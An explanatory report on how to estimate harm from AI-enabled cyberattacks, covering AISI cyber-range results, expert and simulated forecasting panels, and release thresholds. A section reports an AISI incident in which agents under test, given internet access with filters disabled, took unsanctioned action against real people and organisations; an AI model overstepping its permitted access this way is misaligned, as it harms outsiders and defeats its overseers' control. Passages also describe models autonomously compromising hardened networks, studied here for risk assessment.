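The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and small differences among them mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. One more success in ten attempts could easily be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

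The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, while Zero Energy was meant to be much harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to find their own route, and they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

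Other tests also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave the models 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Larger budgets, better tools or a human guiding the model might improve the results. But several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of the Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also let the models reach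 internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of the models' skill, but not of how often they would succeed against a real company with a similar network.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his warning that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

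### From a completed attack to an amount of harm

A success rate on a range is at most one factor in a risk model. In the ransomware scenario of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 6.4% of attempts succeed without AI. If every attempt succeeded, expected damage would rise from about $102 million to:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 100% × $0.8 million = $1.6 billion a year

In the scenario, a higher success rate alone could raise damage to at most $1.6 billion. Even a perfect score on a cyber range would not justify assuming that much damage, because success also depends on the victim deciding to pay, which no range tests. Damage above $1.6 billion would require more groups, more attempts or costlier attacks, and a simulated network provides almost no evidence about these.

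The cost of a run provides a little evidence about how many attempts an attacker could make. An OC2 operation, the kind a lone professional hacker can mount, has a budget of up to $10,000, enough for 59 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at the median cost. Computing costs would therefore not prevent such a hacker from trying repeatedly, but lack of access might, because AISI tested a version without the safeguards that OpenAI's public versions have.

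The range shows what a model can do alone, which is closest to the thresholds for automated attacks in developers' frameworks. It does not measure uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, and a strong attacker might have been able to break into the same network without them. A panel estimating the added harm would still have to decide who would use the models and what they could do without them.

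### Forecasts that were too slow

AISI's researchers underestimated how quickly models would improve at cyber tasks. In November 2025 they estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 they shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The researchers also expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, a test they had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

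Respondents to GovAI's worm survey also seem to have expected slower progress. In the first wave, in mid-2025, they estimated when AI would achieve Elite Exploit Uplift, the survey's hypothetical test result. The median answer was 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters according to Halstead and Righetti's summary, but 2032 and 2030 according to their main text. They write that the forecasts "now appear conservative" because of Claude Mythos.

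They think AI has not met the condition, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they claim it is difficult to rule out that such a version would meet the condition if anyone could download it.

Their evidence is that AI models suddenly got better at writing exploits. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 on the same task. Anthropic also reported a Mythos exploit that met three of the four criteria for an elite exploit, but the software it worked against ran on far fewer than ten million users' systems. Anthropic had not demonstrated an exploit that met all four.

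Halstead and Righetti add that these results came from the developer and expert teams with very large computing budgets, and were not independently verified. Elite Exploit Uplift concerns what moderately skilled hackers could achieve, and neither Anthropic's tests nor AISI's ranges replace a study with hackers at that level.

The other unmet part of GovAI's condition is open release. Haigh expects models with the ability shown on Zero Energy to be available for download during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. With a similar delay, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. That would not by itself fulfil GovAI's condition, because taking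 over a company network is a different task from writing an elite exploit.

A median forecast of 2031 means the forecaster saw an even chance that the event would happen sooner, so one early arrival would be little evidence against any one forecaster. AISI's researchers and both groups in the survey appear to have been wrong in the same direction, which is more worrying because averaging their answers would not remove the error.

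This doesn't discredit the survey's harm estimates, because respondents estimated harm on the assumption that AI had already achieved Elite Exploit Uplift. Someone who expected that uplift much too late could still be right about the damage that would follow.

### Attacks by people using AI tools

Reports of real attacks are another check on the scenarios. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked campaign had used its model. A year later, several governments were dealing with AI-assisted attacks on their systems.

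The European Commission detected a cyberattack on October 22, 2026. A spokesperson called the campaign "AI-generated" and said that the Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution, according to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack*. He would not say who was responsible, and the Commission found the full scale hard to assess. Some of its tools were still offline on November 19, according to BNN Bloomberg's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

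Canada's government announced on November 30 that attackers who appeared to be using AI-enabled tools had been active in its networks for several weeks. Its foreign minister confirmed a breach of a system for export controls, which was out of service until November 28. It is less clear whether AI was used in an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Engadget attributes the attack to AI, but the department said only that a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline, according to the summary in Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026).

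Canada's Cyber Centre says attackers increasingly use tools that can link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). This suggests that the number of attempts may matter more than SaferAI's human and simulated experts thought, but the description doesn't include a count of attacks before and after the tools appeared.

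Canadian officials also said that many of the weaknesses involved were well known and that AI mainly helped attackers find and use them faster. The worm survey focused instead on the difficulty of obtaining elite exploits, which may still be the main obstacle to a worm. For the attacks that governments confirmed in autumn 2026, how quickly defenders fix known flaws may matter at least as much.

The evidence on whether AI helps skilled attackers is mixed. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that current AI would slightly hinder espionage by the most capable states. But Microsoft found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX, a free program in which a language model runs attacks largely by itself. The EU's security response team reportedly detected the same program in the attack on the Commission. This suggests that the hackers consider ARTEX useful, but it doesn't show that they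 succeed more often or do more damage with it.

These cases cannot provide a success rate, because nobody has published the number of failed attempts. They also provide little information about cost, because the official statements describe services taken offline, often as a precaution, but give no total for the losses. Criminals' own claims are not a reliable substitute. In November 2026, a ransomware gang listed Visa and JPMorgan among its victims after both had outages, but the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

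Responding to newly discovered flaws may also cause some harm. The Paypers reports that technical experts blamed hurried repairs for a several-hour halt to US flights and for outages in banking and Microsoft applications. If they are right, AI can cause large losses without a successful attack, by revealing flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. SaferAI's formula counts damage only when an attack succeeds, and GovAI's only when someone releases a worm, so neither would include these losses.

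### Agents that acted with no human attacker

The published scenarios begin with a person, group or state that wants to attack. In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted against outside targets with no such attacker involved. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters.

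AISI confirmed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that agents had done this in only a small number of runs, and that the incident was one of several across the sector. AISI tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy without internet access.

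GovAI's risk model does not cover such an event, because the model requires someone willing to attack, and AISI's staff were running a test. SaferAI's formula starts with the number of criminal groups, which would be zero in this case. Even if experts had answered every question in these studies well, they would not have estimated this risk, because nobody had asked them about it.

### Why the worm forecasts cannot be scored

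The survey's respondents gave two estimates of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, one assuming that AI did not improve further and the other assuming Elite Exploit Uplift. AI improved a great deal in 2026, but Halstead and Righetti do not think it reached Elite Exploit Uplift. The year therefore fell between the two conditions, and its outcome can't be used to score either forecast.

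Even with the right conditions, one year would provide little evidence about which group's estimate was better. The median expert put the baseline chance of a $10 billion worm in a year at about 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 5%. A year without one has a probability of 88% on the first estimate and 95% on the second, which favours the superforecasters by only 1.08 to one. It would take about 30 years without one to favour them by ten to one. A single year with one would favour the experts by 2.4 to one.

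The estimates under Elite Exploit Uplift, 41% and 15%, are further apart, so six or seven years without an event would distinguish them equally well. By then attackers, defenders and models would all have changed, so the years would not be repeated trials of the same risk. Waiting is not a practical test for the most extreme losses, since the median expert's baseline estimate for damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion is about once in a thousand years.

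The historical record is a partial substitute, and Halstead and Righetti used it to reject the respondents' baseline totals. It is a fair check on estimates for a world in which AI does not advance, but much less useful for estimates that assume Elite Exploit Uplift. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that past cyber operations rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers lacked enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, future losses will be larger than past ones, but we cannot tell from the record by how much.

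## What a small panel can support, and attempts to enlarge or simulate it

The panels' estimates cannot yet be checked against events, so readers have to judge them by who gave them and how the researchers combined them. Each published figure comes from between four and about twenty people and is subject to both sampling error and bias. Sampling error depends on who happened to answer, and it shrinks as a panel grows. Bias is error that the members share, and adding more people like them does not reduce it.

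### What a random sample of four or nine could show

Suppose researchers drew experts at random from everyone qualified to answer, and each expert answered independently. Half of all qualified experts would answer above the population median and half below it. The panel's lowest and highest answers fail to enclose this median only if everyone on the panel lands on the same side of it. The chance that all n experts land above it is (1/2)^n, and the chance that they all land below it is the same, so:

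Chance that the range contains the population median = 1 − 2 × (1/2)^n

The table gives this chance for three panel sizes. The last column shows what happens if the researchers drop the lowest and highest answers and use the range of the rest.

| Experts | Full range | Without the lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

Nine randomly chosen experts would therefore reveal a good deal about opinion in the profession, but four would reveal much less, because the profession's median would probably lie outside the range between their two middle answers. The expert figures on capability and willingness in GovAI's worm survey come from four people.

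A range can also contain the median but be too wide to be of much use. In the worm survey, estimates of willingness varied so widely for every class of attacker that they rule out very little. The formula also covers only what experts believe, and doesn't give the probability that the range contains the true value.

### How the experts came to be on the panels

None of the panels was a random sample. Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe their nine experts as a convenience sample, recruited from 43 people who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies. The nine agreed to weeks of work, which may have appealed most to people who already took AI-assisted attacks seriously. Even for those 43 people, the median would be the answer ranked 22nd, so the 34 missing answers could put it almost anywhere.

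Drop-out can also distort the results, and the worm survey had only half as many experts in its second wave. Suppose eight experts estimated a probability at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%, which gives a median of 30%. Even if nobody changed their mind, the median would fall to 10% if only the experts with the four lowest estimates returned for a second wave, and rise to 65% if only those with the four highest did.

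The same people also appear in several studies, or in one study as both reviewer and respondent. Omer Nevo of the security company Irregular is an author of SaferAI's later study, and Halstead and Righetti thank him for his help with theirs. This overlap is hard to avoid because the work requires people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and few do. But when two studies agree, it may be partly because their experts talk to each other and read the same reports.

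Some of the best-informed people, such as those who know about secret state operations, cannot take part in a panel and explain what they know. Even a perfectly random sample of the people free to speak would lack that knowledge. Information about criminals is also patchy because, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues note, attackers usually reveal only their successes and victims may conceal a breach to protect their reputation.

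### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Murray, Quarks and colleagues showed each reviewer a finished baseline model and usually accepted the changes the reviewer suggested. They acknowledge that seeing the model first may have anchored reviewers, keeping their estimates close to the baseline figures. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

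An anchor is particularly harmful when everyone gets the same one. In the pilot, every expert started from a 25% chance that the criminal group would succeed without a model's help. If the true figure were 10%, most of their estimates would probably be too high, and so would the average. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, notes that expert surveys produce substantially different results when organisers frame the question differently.

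Overconfidence makes ranges too narrow. If an expert's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range half as wide as it should be will contain the truth only about 59% of the time. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti's 90% range for the willingness of TA3 attackers, the class that includes criminal groups, is 2% to 5%, which may be too narrow. One of their calculations gives 2% to 17%, although they think it may be too high. The median expert's estimate of the same quantity was 60%, and the median superforecaster's was 90%.

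Halstead and Righetti justify pooling by saying that both systematic and random errors tend to cancel out across individuals. This is true of biases that differ from person to person, since a habitual pessimist offsets a habitual optimist, but not of a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the real chance of an attack succeeding is 40%, but nine experts who haven't heard of a new criminal tool give answers between 15% and 25%, with a median of 20%. Adding ninety more experts who also hadn't heard of it would leave the median near 20% and make it look far more certain. The forecasts that underestimated AI progress may be a real example.

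### How far one person can move the result

The method researchers use to combine experts' answers matters most when one expert disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine experts estimate how many criminal groups would use a model in their attacks, and eight answer 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 15, 15 and 20. The table compares the results if the ninth answers 20 and if the ninth answers 200. The geometric mean is the ninth root of the product of all nine answers. The pooled distribution gives each expert an equal share of the simulated values, as in SaferAI's study. The example assumes that each expert's range is narrow.

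| Summary | Ninth expert says 20 | Ninth expert says 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.2 | 34.2 |
| Geometric mean | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| Median | 13 | 13 |
| 95th percentile of the pooled distribution | About 20 | About 200 |

The median does not reflect the dissenter's view. That is sensible if the ninth expert misread the question, but a mistake if only that expert knows of a service that will bring in many new criminals. The mean more than doubles, to a number that nobody on the panel gave. The pooled distribution barely changes in the middle but has a much higher top end, so it preserves the disagreement as long as the researchers publish more than its average.

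The median is less stable when a panel splits into camps, and a developer who uses it could get a very different estimate by inviting one different expert. In SaferAI's pilot, the five answers for the hardest exercise were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with a mean of 58% and a median of 70%. If one of the people who said 70% had said 38% instead, the mean would have fallen by about 6 points, to 52%, and the median by 32 points, to 38%.

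### Remedies, and how well they work

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The organisers include some of these "seed" questions among the real ones, and for each the expert gives a median and a 90% range. The expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for how often the true answers fall where the expert said they would and one for how narrow the ranges are. An expert with well-calibrated 90% ranges would capture the truth in five or fewer of ten seed questions only about once in 600 tries, so an expert with that record gets almost no weight.

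In a well-known 2019 application of Cooke's method, Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that, for 2050 under strong warming, weighting the specialists by performance gave a median close to the one from weighting them equally. This evidence is inconclusive, because the two estimates barely differ and it will take decades to find out whether either was right.

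Neither SaferAI nor GovAI weighted its human respondents by performance. Suitable seed questions exist, such as how many people completed an attack in a trial whose results are not yet public. But an expert who predicts such trials well might not be as good at predicting how criminals would respond to a model that doesn't exist yet. Performance weights could also make the result from a panel of nine depend on two or three people.

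Discussion has better support, since it improved estimates in Hemming, Walshe and colleagues' test of the IDEA protocol. It also makes people agree more, whether or not the agreement is justified. The spread among the nine human experts in SaferAI's study narrowed by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 on Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Some of this may come from clearing up misunderstandings and some from deference to the group. Organisers can partly separate the two by publishing the first-round answers and asking people why they changed their minds.

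Superforecasters have a proven ability to judge probabilities, which they can bring to a panel. Halstead and Righetti cite a recent study suggesting that a small number of skilled traders account for most of the accuracy of prediction markets, which is a reason to recruit for skill rather than numbers. However, the superforecasters in the worm survey had earned their records in geopolitical tournaments, and they, like the experts, now seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly notes that AI experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting human-level AI.

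Publishing every answer lets other people find mistakes, though it doesn't directly improve the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz found only two cybersecurity studies suitable for a detailed comparison with simulated experts, both by SaferAI, because few researchers release individual estimates with the reasons for them. Those records let them trace one large discrepancy to an ambiguous question about ransom payments, which would have been much harder if SaferAI had published only averages.

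### Why a larger panel helps less than it seems to

If experts' errors are related, each new member adds less information than the last. Suppose that all the experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of c. A panel of n is then only as reliable as a smaller number of experts with unrelated errors:

Effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

| Panel size | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
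|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The correlations are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them for cyber panels. With a correlation of 0.3, going from nine experts to 272 would add the equivalent of less than one independent expert. Recruiting people with different employers, training and sources of information could do more by reducing the correlation.

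Enlarging a panel helps more with uncovering facts that few people know. If one in ten qualified experts knows something important, a random panel of four has a 34% chance of including one of them, a panel of nine has a 61% chance, and a panel of 22 has a 90% chance. That person still has to mention it, and the others have to recognise its importance, which is another reason to include a discussion.

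Panels in other fields vary in size. Bamber and colleagues had 22 experts, while Lorenz and Fritz could use the answers of only 14. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used several hundred experts for its 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, but they had hundreds of quantities to estimate over several years. A study with many experts in total can therefore have only a few for each question.

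### A survey of 272 experts

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers AI risks in general. It surveyed 272 experts from many countries in a three-round Delphi process in late 2025. The experts judged the likelihood and severity of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, both if governments and companies carried on as before and if they took pragmatic precautions.

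With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The combined category of weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with precautions. The average estimate for a separate category, dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The cyber panels are too small to measure expert opinion that precisely.

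The figure is much more precise than the question participants were asked. The weapons and cyberattacks category also covers biological and autonomous weapons, and participants did not judge a particular attacker, target or AI test result. A developer therefore cannot use the figure to work out how much harm a given hacking ability would add. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, and that the severity levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. As they describe the scale, severe financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. Much of the damage in GovAI's worm scenario would fall in the gap between them.

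The answers are also difficult to combine. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The categories overlap, so the participants may have thought the overall chance was much lower, but it can't be calculated from their separate ratings. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe and warn against reading them as calibrated real-world frequencies.

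A large survey can measure disagreement without resolving it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely it was that AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

### The National Academies' consultation

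A few experts can also write a joint assessment. The American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took this approach in June 2026 in a "rapid expert consultation", *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) are responsible for its conclusions. According to the news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), they say that society as a whole needs a higher basic level of cybersecurity, including better software and a faster response to threats.

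The National Academies name five people who advised the authors and five more who reviewed the text. These ten and the authors do not amount to a panel of 13, because the reviewers did not see the final draft and nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions. The authors also talked with the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, but the text is their own assessment, not a tally of separate answers.

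This format has advantages over a survey. Authors can develop an argument in full and don't have to reduce a complicated answer to a percentage. One of the advisers is a retired admiral who heads Texas Cyber Command, and his background may let him steer authors away from an error without revealing how he knows. But readers cannot see how much the contributors disagreed, and an agreed text does not provide a distribution that a developer could put into a risk model.

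### Simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz write that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that each specialist may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They and SaferAI have both tried using language models in place of the experts. Mario Fritz is an author of both studies, so the two efforts are not entirely separate.

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine humans in the scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies. Their probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These shortfalls compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 54% lower, the total would be about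 ten times lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimated increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues think their simulated results may systematically understate the risk. This matters because eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift. But a few very high answers heavily influenced the human average, so the lower simulated figures could be closer to the truth. The simulated experts varied less than the humans, and a second round did not improve their estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder exercise, which the instructions should have ruled out.

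Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took three hacking benchmarks, hid the score of one AI agent at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. They simulated the experts with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, though one of the three open models they also tried had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

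A correlation only shows that high estimates go with high scores, and it would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true value. The average error is more informative: it was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two main models, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, became negative. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement. The simulated experts were therefore good at judging which AI systems were strongest, which is much easier than predicting how many criminals would use them. On BountyBench, much of the high correlation came from differences in difficulty between types of task, and within a single type it averaged only 0.71. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden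 agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation a developer faces when assessing a new and more powerful model.

The stated ranges were also unreliable. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals.

Simulated panels are easy to enlarge, but their members are hardly independent. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed on average by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Using several models therefore adds more variety than adding personas, although models trained on the same public reports could still make the same errors.

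### When simulated and human panels agree

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5.0 points from those of Group A, which expected more uplift than Group B. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from Group B on average. If Group B was right, GPT-5.1 was wrong by that much despite closely matching Group A.

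Some of the pilot's human experts thought its two-hour exercise was tedious rather than difficult. The human groups gave the criminals a 30% to 39% chance of success, while the simulated experts gave 51% to 61%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the inflated solving time may explain the difference. If so, the models' estimates relied on solving time as a measure of difficulty, and the human experts may have added the experience to distrust it.

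The results for the ambiguous ransom question are harder to interpret. SaferAI's material listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the amount when a victim does pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of ability. The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing that the answers disagreed with the humans', so the later agreement is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt.

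Simulated experts can also agree with each other and differ from humans. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. Neither figure can be checked yet. Lorenz and Fritz treat the human answers as a reference rather than the truth, and accept that none of their tests can prove an estimate accurate when nobody can observe the quantity.

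Their most practical result may be that researchers can rerun a simulated panel when the evidence changes. Adding newer observations of the ice sheets lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. In cybersecurity, where estimates can go out of date in months, researchers could use the same procedure to find which answers depend on old evidence and then ask human experts those questions.

### The case for a rough number

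Halstead and Righetti accept that their data are fragmentary, their sample is small and people may trust a number too much. They still prefer to give a number because the main alternative is intuition, which is also prone to bias and much harder to examine. A developer that decides a model gives "meaningful" uplift is also judging probability and harm, perhaps after consulting even fewer people. If it writes down its estimates, others can see which assumptions they disagree with.

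The worm survey supports this argument. Using only words, the authors and respondents might all have called the danger from criminal groups "uncertain" and never noticed how much they disagreed. The numbers don't establish who is right, but they show which question needs more research.

A rough estimate can also be enough for some decisions. If a developer would take the same precautions for $2 billion of added damage a year as for $20 billion, it doesn't need to know which figure is correct. Halstead and Righetti offer their figures as a guide to the order of magnitude. Murray, Quarks and colleagues are more cautious about their numbers, and publish them so that other experts can find and correct specific errors.

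People may repeat the number and leave out the warnings. Halstead and Righetti try to prevent this by giving ranges and stating their confidence in words, which they compare to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's approach. They mark their estimate of 2% to 5% for TA3 attackers as "low" confidence. Without that label, a reader could easily mistake the range for a precise finding.

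## From harm estimates to a threshold and a release decision

A panel may estimate that a model would add $2 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks, but before the developer can decide whether to release it, somebody has to decide how much added harm is acceptable. Knowing a lot about attackers doesn't give anyone special authority to make that second decision.

### Who sets the limit

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call defining intolerable risk a societal challenge, not a statistical one. They point out that people mostly don't choose to run the risk of an AI-enabled attack. Companies and governments control the risk, other people bear it, and public opinion takes time to force a change in safety standards.

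A year earlier, the same research centre at Berkeley had proposed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) that regulators set the acceptable level of harm and developers keep their models below it. Developers would also estimate the risk of single catastrophic events. The company that wants to sell the model would then supply the number that regulators compare with the limit, so outsiders would need to see how the company estimated it.

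California's SB 53 and OpenAI's frameworks state the size of a single event but not an acceptable frequency, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys' estimates of expected loss per year. A 5% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack and a 50% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack both give an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year, and either attack would be at least as large as the $1 billion event in SB 53. A developer might accept one of these risks but not the other.

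### Working back from a limit to a threshold

A threshold can be found by working backwards from the invented worm example. In that example, a worm did $10 billion of damage, there was a 50% chance that some lone professional hacker (TA2) would be willing to release one, and states had a 2.5% chance of attacking in a given year. An AI model that raised the hackers' capability from 1% to 25% added about $1.17 billion a year in expected damage.

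Suppose the developer will accept at most $0.5 billion a year in added damage. If c is the hackers' capability with the model's help, then:

Added damage = $10 billion × 0.975 × 0.5 × (c − 0.01)

The 0.975 is the chance that no state attacks, and the 0.5 is the hackers' willingness to attack. The added damage reaches $0.5 billion when c, the share of TA2 hackers who could launch a worm, is about 11%, so the developer would set its capability threshold there.

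The answer depends heavily on the assumed damage.

| Damage per worm | TA2 capability at which the limit is reached |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never |
| $2 billion | 52% |
| $5 billion | 22% |
| $10 billion | 11% |
| $50 billion | 3% |
| $150 billion | 1.7% |

Halstead and Righetti's damage range for one worm, $1 billion to $150 billion, covers the whole table. Two developers who chose different figures from that range could agree on the limit, the hackers and every test result, yet one would have a strict threshold and the other none. Willingness matters just as much. With $10 billion of damage but a willingness of 5%, no level of capability reaches the limit either. The worm survey's respondents disagreed about willingness more than about almost anything else.

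The first row also shows a weakness of using expected loss alone. If every TA2 hacker could launch a $1 billion worm, the chance of one in a given year would rise from 3% to 51%, but expected annual damage would rise by only $0.48 billion. The developer would stay within its limit despite a roughly even chance each year of an event the size of the one in SB 53. A second limit, on the chance of a single large event, would fix this.

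### Allowing for uncertainty

A developer also needs a rule for comparing an uncertain estimate with a fixed limit. Raman and colleagues offer two options, which are to compare the limit with the mean estimate of uplift or with the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the limit is $5 billion a year and the mean estimate is $3 billion, with a confidence interval from $0.5 billion to $18 billion. The model passes if the developer uses the mean but fails if it uses the upper end.

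If the interval overlaps the limit, they recommend a larger study to narrow it. This works for an uplift trial, where more participants reduce the sampling error, but less well for a panel whose members share the same mistaken belief. The upper-bound rule would also be very strict. The 90% ranges in the worm survey spanned a factor of ten to a hundred, so a model could fail because the experts were uncertain.

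Raman and colleagues would accept some of this strictness. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and would require action at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the risk becomes severe. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to human expert ability. They would also set some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, since users can get around nearly all of them.

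In the worm example, halving the limit to leave a margin of safety would lower the threshold from 11% to 6%. The damage assumption has a larger effect on the threshold, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is more than a twofold margin can cover.

### A harm limit for every company

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum standard, which companies could exceed, and a shared way to measure it. They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assume how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would bring and how often those attempts would succeed. For ransomware and similar intrusions at large companies, the calculation is:

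Added harm = 10% × 50,000 attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Over all ten kinds, public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, far above the two limits that Anterola and colleagues consider, $1 billion and $0.5 billion. They chose the input values themselves to illustrate the method, without an expert panel, and say that a mature version should replace these values with estimates from the IDEA protocol, incident data and audits.

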